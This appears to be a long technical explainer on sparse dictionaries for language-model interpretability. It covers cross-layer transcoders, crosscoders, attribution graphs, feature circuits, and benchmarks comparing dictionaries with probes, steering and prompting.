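In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs of this size for the base version of Qwen3-8B. Sparse decoding and a different division of the weights together reduced the time per training step on 128 graphics processors from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. At that rate, training on their 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours instead of 111. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs and building attribution graphs from them.

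Zhuo and colleagues also changed how the CLT selects its active latents. Giving every layer ten latents per token wastes some of them, because the middle layers are harder to reconstruct than the others. Cross-Layer TopK instead ranks the latents of all 36 layers together and keeps the best 360 for each token.

| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Influence through latents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
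| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK, ten latents per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

Most of the improvement in FVU over JumpReLU comes from using TopK. Ranking the layers together accounts for only about 0.6 of the 5.1 percentage points. The JumpReLU baseline was also weak, because two fifths of its latents were dead and it never reached its target L0. The gain in influence through latents is more clearly due to the new method, although it was measured on only 100 prompts. Zhuo and colleagues say the decoder's quadratic growth kept them from training anything larger.

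### The multi-layer models in Gemma Scope 2

This growth helps explain why the crosscoders Google DeepMind released cover only four layers of each model. McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, using the residual stream at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. In the 27B model these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The crosscoders have between about 65,000 and 1 million latents. Researchers can use them to see that a feature present at layer 16 is still there at layer 40. But if a latent reads from layer 31, they can't tell from the crosscoder where between layers 17 and 31 the feature first appeared.

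The suite has CLTs covering every layer only for the 270M and 1B models. The 1B model has 26 layers, so its CLT needs 351 decoder matrices. The 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953, and each matrix would be larger because its residual stream has more dimensions.

To save compute, the researchers started the multi-layer models from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. Matryoshka training puts a dictionary's more general latents first, so they could take the first part of each dictionary and join the parts. But the joined dictionary had many latents for the same concepts.

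They solved this by starting from the earliest layer. Each time they chose a latent, they marked the latents in later dictionaries whose encoder rows best matched its direction. When they reached those layers, they chose only from the unmarked latents. The combined dictionary at first had far more active latents than it should, so they set a high target for L0 and lowered it over 50,000 training steps.

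In a crosscoder trained this way, the latents' directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a multi-layer model needs. It could also mean that training doesn't move latents far from any starting point. One of the main reasons to train a crosscoder is to find features spread over several layers. Such a feature may have no good single-layer latent, so starting from single-layer latents could make it harder to find.

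### When a latent skips a step

Merging a chain of Copenhagen latents into one makes a graph easier to read, but the merged graph may not match what the model does. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model itself works this way, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism.

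Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the problem on a tiny network whose workings they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first MLP compares each pair:

p = ReLU(a − b − 1), q = ReLU(b − a − 1)

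r = ReLU(c − d − 1), s = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of p and q is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The second MLP has a single neuron, t = ReLU(p + q + r + s − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both MLPs perfectly without using any latents at the second layer. Eight latents at the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer straight into the prediction for the second MLP. In the network itself, the neuron in the second MLP needs the results of the four neurons in the first, and cutting that connection breaks the network. A researcher reading this CLT would instead conclude that the network goes from inputs to answer in one step. A pair of per-layer transcoders showed both steps.

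The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. CLTs usually treat all of a latent's directions as one long vector and penalise its length. If a latent already writes to one layer with a direction of length 1, writing to a second layer with the same strength raises the length from 1 to 1.41. Using a new latent for the second layer would add 1. TopK doesn't penalise length, so an active latent can write to more layers without penalty. Cross-Layer TopK may encourage the shortcut further, since it ranks latents by the total size of what they write, which favours those that write to many layers.

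Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers at every layer. On several dozen prompts for Gemma 2 2B, almost all the contributions to the output in CLT graphs came from layers 0 and 1, whereas with per-layer transcoders every layer contributed about equally.

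The results for Qwen3-8B only partly fit this. Zhuo and colleagues found that the last layer averaged 0.9 active latents and the third averaged 13.8, and they also attribute the high number in the early layers to how easily those layers can write to later ones. But the number peaked at layer 16 for both Cross-Layer TopK and JumpReLU, so CLTs don't always concentrate their active latents in the first layers.

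The most concrete evidence from a real model concerns the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Per-layer transcoders had one group of latents that promoted words about selling and another that promoted present-tense verbs. The verb latents also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, so they weren't specific to the licence. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling". The CLT had no latents matching the verb group. Its graph suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph suggested general grammar with a memorised correction.

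One reader of the post suggested that the CLT might just have missed a latent. The researchers agreed that it had, but argued that the penalty makes such omissions systematic. Another reader pointed out that a single layer can solve the toy task correctly, and asked whether the number of steps then matters. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, because the answer itself is already visible. A third reader proposed testing inputs other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table and the real network should give different answers. Such a test would show a failed prediction as well as a wrong mechanism.

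Lange and colleagues also accept that the CLT could be right about the licence. The model may use a lookup table, and the extra steps may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders aren't a reliable standard either. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that even a transcoder for a single layer can use a different mechanism from the network it imitates. The note's example is a network that computes absolute values with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

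Researchers can check a CLT by changing a latent's direction in the real model and comparing the effects with the CLT's predictions. For their small model, Ameisen and colleagues found that one latent's influence on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. These results support using CLTs to suggest mechanisms, but an arrow that spans many layers needs its own test.

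Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be penalising the length of each direction separately, as the original crosscoders did. They hadn't tried it, but one reader who had, while training CLTs for Qwen 3, saw little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400 and rule out the longest jumps, although a latent could still skip steps within its five layers. Lindsey and colleagues limited crosscoder latents to windows of layers and found no width that stood out, but they were comparing loss and compute, not checking whether the latents followed the model's own steps.

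## What can be traced through the network with these dictionaries?

With a dictionary at every layer, researchers can find where in a network a property appears and connect latents across layers to see how one leads to another. They have used this to study why models decline some questions, how models match verbs to subjects, and how models answer questions that take two steps. The results can be detailed, but they usually don't explain how the model computes its attention patterns, and people still do most of the interpretation.

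### Searching every layer for one property

A chat model asked about a basketball player who doesn't exist may respond that it lacks the information or may invent an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma Scope's residual stream dictionaries at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for latents that show whether the model recognises a name.

The researchers took players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an online database, and had the models complete facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels are probably wrong, because a model can guess a fact about a name it doesn't recognise.

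For each latent, the researchers measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference between the two rates is the latent's separation score. For example, a latent active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 for players. The researchers wanted latents that worked for every kind of entity, so they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

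In Gemma 2 2B, the best latents' scores for separating known from unknown names rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Latents in early layers were also more specialised. The best latent for unknown entities fires on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on a film called "20 Angry Men". Since the scores stayed high after the peak, a dictionary for the middle layer alone would probably have contained good latents too. Searching all layers also showed that recognition develops in the first third of the network.

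The researchers then steered the chat version of the model by adding a latent's direction to the residual stream as the model ran. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the "unknown" latent raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types, and steering with the "known" latent lowered them slightly. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the "known" latent was added. With the "unknown" latent added, it declined to answer a question about a famous player.

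These interventions were strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector. A second test is more convincing because it adds nothing to the stream. The researchers changed every matrix that writes to the stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects of steering were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The dictionaries were trained on the base model, but steering the chat model with their latents changed whether it refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had.

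They also followed the effect into later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" latent reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the "known" latent increased it. The researchers could make this connection because they knew from earlier work on factual recall which kind of head to look for. Tracing an unfamiliar behaviour requires a way to find the connections without such prior knowledge.

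### Circuits made of latents

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from latents in Pythia-70M. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer.

Their method compares two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's preference between two verbs as

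m = log P(are) − log P(is).

For every latent active on the first prompt, they estimate how m would change if the latent had the activation it has on the second prompt:

estimated effect = (slope of m along the latent) × (second activation − first activation).

Suppose a latent for singular nouns has an activation of 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and each unit of activation lowers m by 0.5. The estimated effect of changing the activation from 3 to 0 is −0.5 × (0 − 3) = 1.5, so the latent matters for choosing "is" over "are".

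Like the attribution estimate for the Kobe Bryant prompt, this avoids a separate run for each latent. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them. The estimates were too low in the earliest parts of the network, so the researchers used slopes at ten points between the two activations instead of a single slope. They then kept the latents with large effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way. They also added the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, which made up 1% to 15% of the variance, to the circuit as extra nodes.

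To check how much of the behaviour a circuit explains, the researchers hold everything outside it at its average value and measure m again. The faithfulness score is

(m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing),

so 1 means that the circuit explains all of the model's performance and 0 means that it explains none. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance. A circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half.

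That comparison favours the latents, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Performance dropped severely when the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream, but less when they removed those for attention and MLP outputs. They calculated faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because latents in earlier layers respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

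One circuit handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb forms. Latents that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The researchers kept the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label them all. Their account of the grammar is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, which means it explains about a fifth of the model's performance.

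### Removing a cue from a classifier

The same method can show which cues a classifier relies on. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier based on Pythia-70M to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. When they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it relied mostly on gender.

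The circuit behind the classifier's decisions contained 67 latents. The researchers read the text that each one fired on and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They switched those 55 off and, in a further version, then retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
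|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Guessing would give a gender score of 50%, so the edited classifier hardly used gender. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier got wrong most often. Almost none of the neurons made sense to a reader, so the researchers had to choose those 55 using the balanced data, and the result was still much worse.

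The procedure doesn't require balanced labels or advance knowledge of the unwanted cue. But in this test, the people judging the latents had designed the biased data set and knew to expect gender. A cue nobody anticipated might be harder to spot among 67 latents.

Marks and colleagues also automated the search for circuits by grouping similar predictions and computing a circuit for each group, which produced thousands of circuits. In one group, the model continues a numbered sequence, such as predicting "4" after a new "A" when "A3" appeared earlier. The circuit for this apparently single skill combined latents for counting upwards with latents that recognise the repeated pattern and copy the number.

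### How to build an attribution graph

Researchers can build an attribution graph from a single prompt, without a contrasting one. Ameisen and colleagues use essentially the same method as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, extended to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

"Circuit Tracing" begins by replacing all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). For a small 18-layer model, the resulting replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

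To study one prompt, researchers bring the replacement model closer to the original. They record where each attention head attended in the original model and how that model rescaled the residual stream, and hold both fixed. Then, for every layer and token, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the prediction of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The output now matches the original exactly, but only because these error terms supply whatever the CLT missed. The two models could still reach that output by different steps.

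Each latent's pre-activation is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes: latents, token embeddings from the prompt, and errors. The weight on each contribution accounts for every path from the earlier node to the later latent, whether through the residual stream or attention heads. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.

About a hundred latents are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. Their default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 arrows. Pruning more aggressively makes a graph easier to read but less complete, as this example for a prompt about an acronym shows:

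| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, not counting errors.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it reasons in several steps and plans ahead. Several other groups then rebuilt the method for open models. Anthropic released a library written by two of its research fellows and described in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations published a review of the early results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents.

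One prompt they gave Gemma 2 2B was "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The graph showed latents for Texas becoming active first, followed by latents that promote the word "Austin". It also showed shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. The one-layer study of the Kobe Bryant prompt could not reveal routes like these.

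A simplified graph with invented numbers shows how to compare the two routes. The table gives the share of each node's total input that comes from each source.

| Node | Share of its input from each source |
|---|---|
| Texas latents | Dallas 80%, errors 20% |
| "Say Austin" latents | Texas 50%, "capital" 30%, errors 20% |
| Output "Austin" | "Say Austin" 70%, Dallas 20%, errors 10% |

The influence of a route is the product of the shares along it. The route from Dallas through Texas has an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the shortcut has 0.20, so Dallas has a total influence of 0.48. The word "capital" has an influence of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The remaining 0.31 comes from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the words of the prompt, here 0.48 + 0.21 = 0.69.

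This graph predicts that suppressing the Texas latents would make "Austin" less likely, but that the shortcut would still raise its probability somewhat. Researchers have to test such predictions in the original model, since the graph describes only the replacement model.

Ameisen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph contained one route that estimated the size of the answer and another that computed its last digit. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, from 6 + 6.

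The tests support the broad division into two routes better than they support the details. The researchers usually changed a whole group of latents at once and looked at the direction of the effects. They also tried several ranges of layers and typically reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a prediction easier to confirm.

### Graphs from CLTs and from per-layer transcoders

Researchers can also build this kind of graph from a separate transcoder at each layer. McDougall and colleagues compared such a per-layer graph with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, using the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", which the model should complete as an acronym. The CLT graph needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the influence on the output. Adding skip connections, which handle the linear part of an MLP separately, reduced the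 number needed in both graphs.

That result comes from one prompt, but the Neuronpedia review by Lindsey and colleagues reports a similar one across 260 prompts in GPT-2. The CLTs had 32,768 latents per layer and the per-layer transcoders had 131,072, so both had roughly the same number of parameters. The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, though the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". Size alone therefore doesn't explain the CLTs' advantage.

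The two studies disagree about skip connections. In GPT-2, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders but did not improve the replacement score. The reviewers suspect that these connections pass on errors from earlier layers.

The apparent advantage of CLTs also depends on the measure. In the 18-layer model example where the CLT's replacement score was 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders' was 0.37, completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, meaning that about a fifth of the input to important nodes came from errors in both graphs. The replacement scores can still differ because a route loses some of its influence to errors at each node, so longer routes lose more. A route that keeps 80% of its influence at every step has 60% left after 2.3 steps, and one that keeps 78% has 40% left after 3.7. Those step counts are the average path lengths that Ameisen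 and colleagues found for CLT and per-layer graphs on a different prompt, so shorter routes could explain most of the gap. If the CLT shortened them by skipping steps that the model takes, its higher score would not mean a more accurate graph.

### What fixed attention hides

Attribution graphs show which information attention heads moved between tokens, but not why the heads attended where they did. For some prompts, the reason they attended there is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces this output back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Older research had already found this mechanism in small models.

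Multiple-choice questions present the same problem. When Haiku answered "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was right. The researchers had to search by hand to find three latents that fired on correct options, and they confirmed by intervention that these latents mattered.

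The latents for unknown entities in Gemma 2 also affect attention. If they prevent an answer partly by reducing later heads' attention to a name, a graph with fixed attention will leave out that part of their effect. Refusals are also difficult to trace because the graph includes only latents that were on. In Haiku, latents for known entities normally suppress latents for "can't answer". To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" latents were off. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

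In principle, researchers could explain attention with pairs of latents, one on the token that attends and one on the token it attends to. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, and several attention heads may perform one function together. The Neuronpedia review mentions a proposed extension that accounts for attention, but no one had yet reproduced it on open models.

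### When errors block the trail

An error node has no arrows leading into it, so a path traced back to one ends there. This happens most often on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

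This matters for safety research because people trying to get around a model's refusals often write such prompts. Wider dictionaries or more varied training text might help, but part of the error may persist at any width. Lindsey and colleagues also report in their review that errors often obscure the important circuits in open models.

### From one prompt to a general rule

A graph for 36 + 59 records only one run of the model. To learn how the model adds numbers in general, researchers have to compare many runs and find a rule that covers them all.

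Addition shows how difficult that can be. Many of the latents for it resemble entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. A latent that reads two numbers directly has a pre-activation that adds a contribution from each, so

pre(1, 4) + pre(2, 3) = pre(1, 3) + pre(2, 4).

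A latent for "the sum is 5" should fire on both pairs on the left, so both values must exceed its threshold. At least one value on the right must then exceed it too, and the latent also fires on a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't detect the sum in a single step.

Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but the graphs don't recover this structure. According to the Neuronpedia review, transcoder training favors preserving information but not geometry, so a transcoder can break a smooth shape into separate table entries. A graph could therefore describe every individual sum correctly without showing the general rule behind them.

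The CLT's weights don't depend on the prompt, but general rules are hard to read from them. Millions of latents write to the same residual stream, so two that never fire together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues got clear results for addition by considering only latents active on sums of two numbers below 100. Weighting each connection by how often its latents fire together also helps, but it misses cases in which one latent always prevents another from firing.

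### The work of reading a graph

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Someone has to read the text on which each latent fires, label it and group the latents that do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways of grouping latents automatically, but none covered all their cases. They found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones, although they mislabelled some latents. For example, they took the latent for 6 + 9 to be one for sums ending in 5 when they labelled it from ordinary text.

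Feature splitting adds to the work of tracing. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no latent that was active on all of them. So a researcher who finds a "say 'during'" latent on one prompt can't assume that it plays the same role on the next. The latents also became more specific as the CLT grew.

Many of these limits date from March 2025, and progress since then has been uneven. The AI agent that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando described in 2026 can propose and test explanations for single latents, which is only part of reading a graph. Model size is also a constraint. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours. Most early open replications used models with 4 billion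 parameters or fewer, whose mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Haiku. Zhuo and colleagues have since trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B.

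## Do the dictionaries help in practice, compared with simpler tools?

Dictionaries usually don't work better than simpler tools if the user already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. In the main comparisons of 2025, simple methods detected known concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and prompting steered models far better. The case for dictionaries is stronger when researchers want to find something they hadn't thought to look for, although simpler methods have turned out to be good at that too.

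### Probes, steering vectors and prompts

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to push its output towards a concept. Prompting means asking the model in words.

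The simplest way to get a direction for a concept is the difference in means:

w = (average activation on text with the concept) − (average activation on text without it).

The dot product h · w then measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation vector h, and adding αw to h steers the model towards the concept with strength α.

These tools need very little computation. A probe for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has one weight for each of the 3,584 dimensions and a bias, whereas a wide dictionary for the same stream has nearly a billion parameters. Probes for all 42 layers would have only about 150,000 parameters in total, so anyone with labelled examples can easily search the whole network. A dictionary's advantage is that it needs no labels and covers many concepts at once.

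### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an informal report on whether dictionaries could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They were most interested in kinds of prompt that the training examples didn't cover. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful latents to do well on these, because it should be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples.

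The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary instructions from another. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also put some harmful text in innocuous prompts, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocuous tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

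The researchers scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. A combination of about 20 latents fit the training set but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

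This comparison used only layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probing worked most reliably. Another layer's dictionary might have had a better latent for harmful intent, but the probe was already almost perfect, so dictionaries for more layers could at best have matched it.

### A hundred and thirteen other tasks

One task may be unrepresentative, so the broader test by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is more informative. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They then tested whether adding classifiers built on latents to a set of five standard methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

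With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked the latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding a method can lower the average because the method that scores best on validation data sometimes scores worse than another on test data.

The researchers had expected latents to help more when the data were poor. They used between 2 and 1,024 training examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Latents had no meaningful average advantage in any of these tests. On eight tasks whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples, latents often did worse than logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe.

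In one of those eight tasks, a latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its written explanation mentioned living rooms but gave no indication that the latent responded mainly to English.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on a single biology-related task. Its researchers took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied that approach on 60 tasks, the latents' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added to the competing methods a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent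 Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted the autoencoders to win, but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative.

The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers chose because the standard methods did best there. That choice may have hurt the dictionaries, which might do best at a different layer. A fairer test would use the best layer for each method on each task. The researchers replicated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B, so the outcome doesn't depend on one model.

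### Why a probe can beat a good dictionary

Part of the explanation is that a dictionary loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the original Gemma Scope reconstructions instead of the activations, it did only about 0.002 worse on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 worse on new ones. The part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct therefore contained something that helped the probe generalise.

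A second possibility is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, so even an ideal dictionary would have no short list of latents for it. A third is that the latents for accidental patterns are just as clean as those for the real signal, so using only a few latents doesn't prevent picking the wrong ones. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these causes contribute.

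Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected to judging dictionaries by such tests. He expects that even if a dictionary decomposed the activations perfectly, classifiers using a few of its latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. He thinks the experiments test a separate claim, that classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

Another reader of the DeepMind report made a related point. A probe is fitted directly to the labels, whereas a latent may represent the model's concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the labelers'. Even a latent that matched the model's concept perfectly would then score worse than the probe. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, and this would be a better test of whether latents match what the model represents. But a company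 that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector for its own definition of harm, so the probe's advantage still matters for that purpose.

### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. It takes 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. The other methods learn from 144 examples per concept, which another language model helped to write.

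To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5,

and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore can't do well by cramming in the concept and ruining the text. The averages over the four layers were:

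| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that bad descriptions caused much of the dictionaries' poor performance in detection. When the researchers ignored the descriptions and picked whichever latent best separated the labelled examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods. Wu and colleagues accept that the dictionaries' poor results partly reflect weaknesses in automatic explanations, which tend to describe individual words and miss abstract concepts.

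Better selection didn't improve steering, though. Similarly, linear probes were nearly the best at detecting concepts but worse than latents at steering. A direction can therefore be good for recognising a concept without being good for making the model produce it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrated the dictionaries. They labelled latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag each post with its topics. If a latent fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others, it became a candidate for baseball. They also required evidence that the latent affected the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

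With these labels, steering on several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still below prompting. Steering with latents scored nearly as high as prompting on including the concept, so the remaining gap is mostly in fluency and following instructions. This fits the researchers' description of steering as a form of controlled damage to the model.

LoRA's score isn't directly comparable because it comes from the original *AxBench* concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels. Their selected latents steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia descriptions, so part of the improvement came from choosing good latents. *AxBench* probably underestimated the best latents in a dictionary, but these results don't show that a user who starts with a concept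 will find a latent that works.

Layer coverage probably matters little for the main result. *AxBench* used layers 10 and 20 of the Gemma 2 2B chat model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B chat model. Across these layers, the latents' steering scores ranged only from 0.140 to 0.191, while prompting always scored at least 0.698. Jørgensen and Hansen used layers 17 and 32 of the 9B model, and got better results mainly by changing how they selected and labelled latents. Changing several layers at once might help more, as it did when Laptev and colleagues suppressed a topic, but neither steering comparison tried it.

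### Does better reconstruction make a dictionary more useful?

Most new kinds of autoencoder have been promoted for their lower reconstruction error at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether lower error leads to better results on other tasks. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven kinds, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. These included reconstruction, interpretability, absorption, how well one latent detects a known concept, and how well changing some latents alters one fact without altering others. In one test, the change should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

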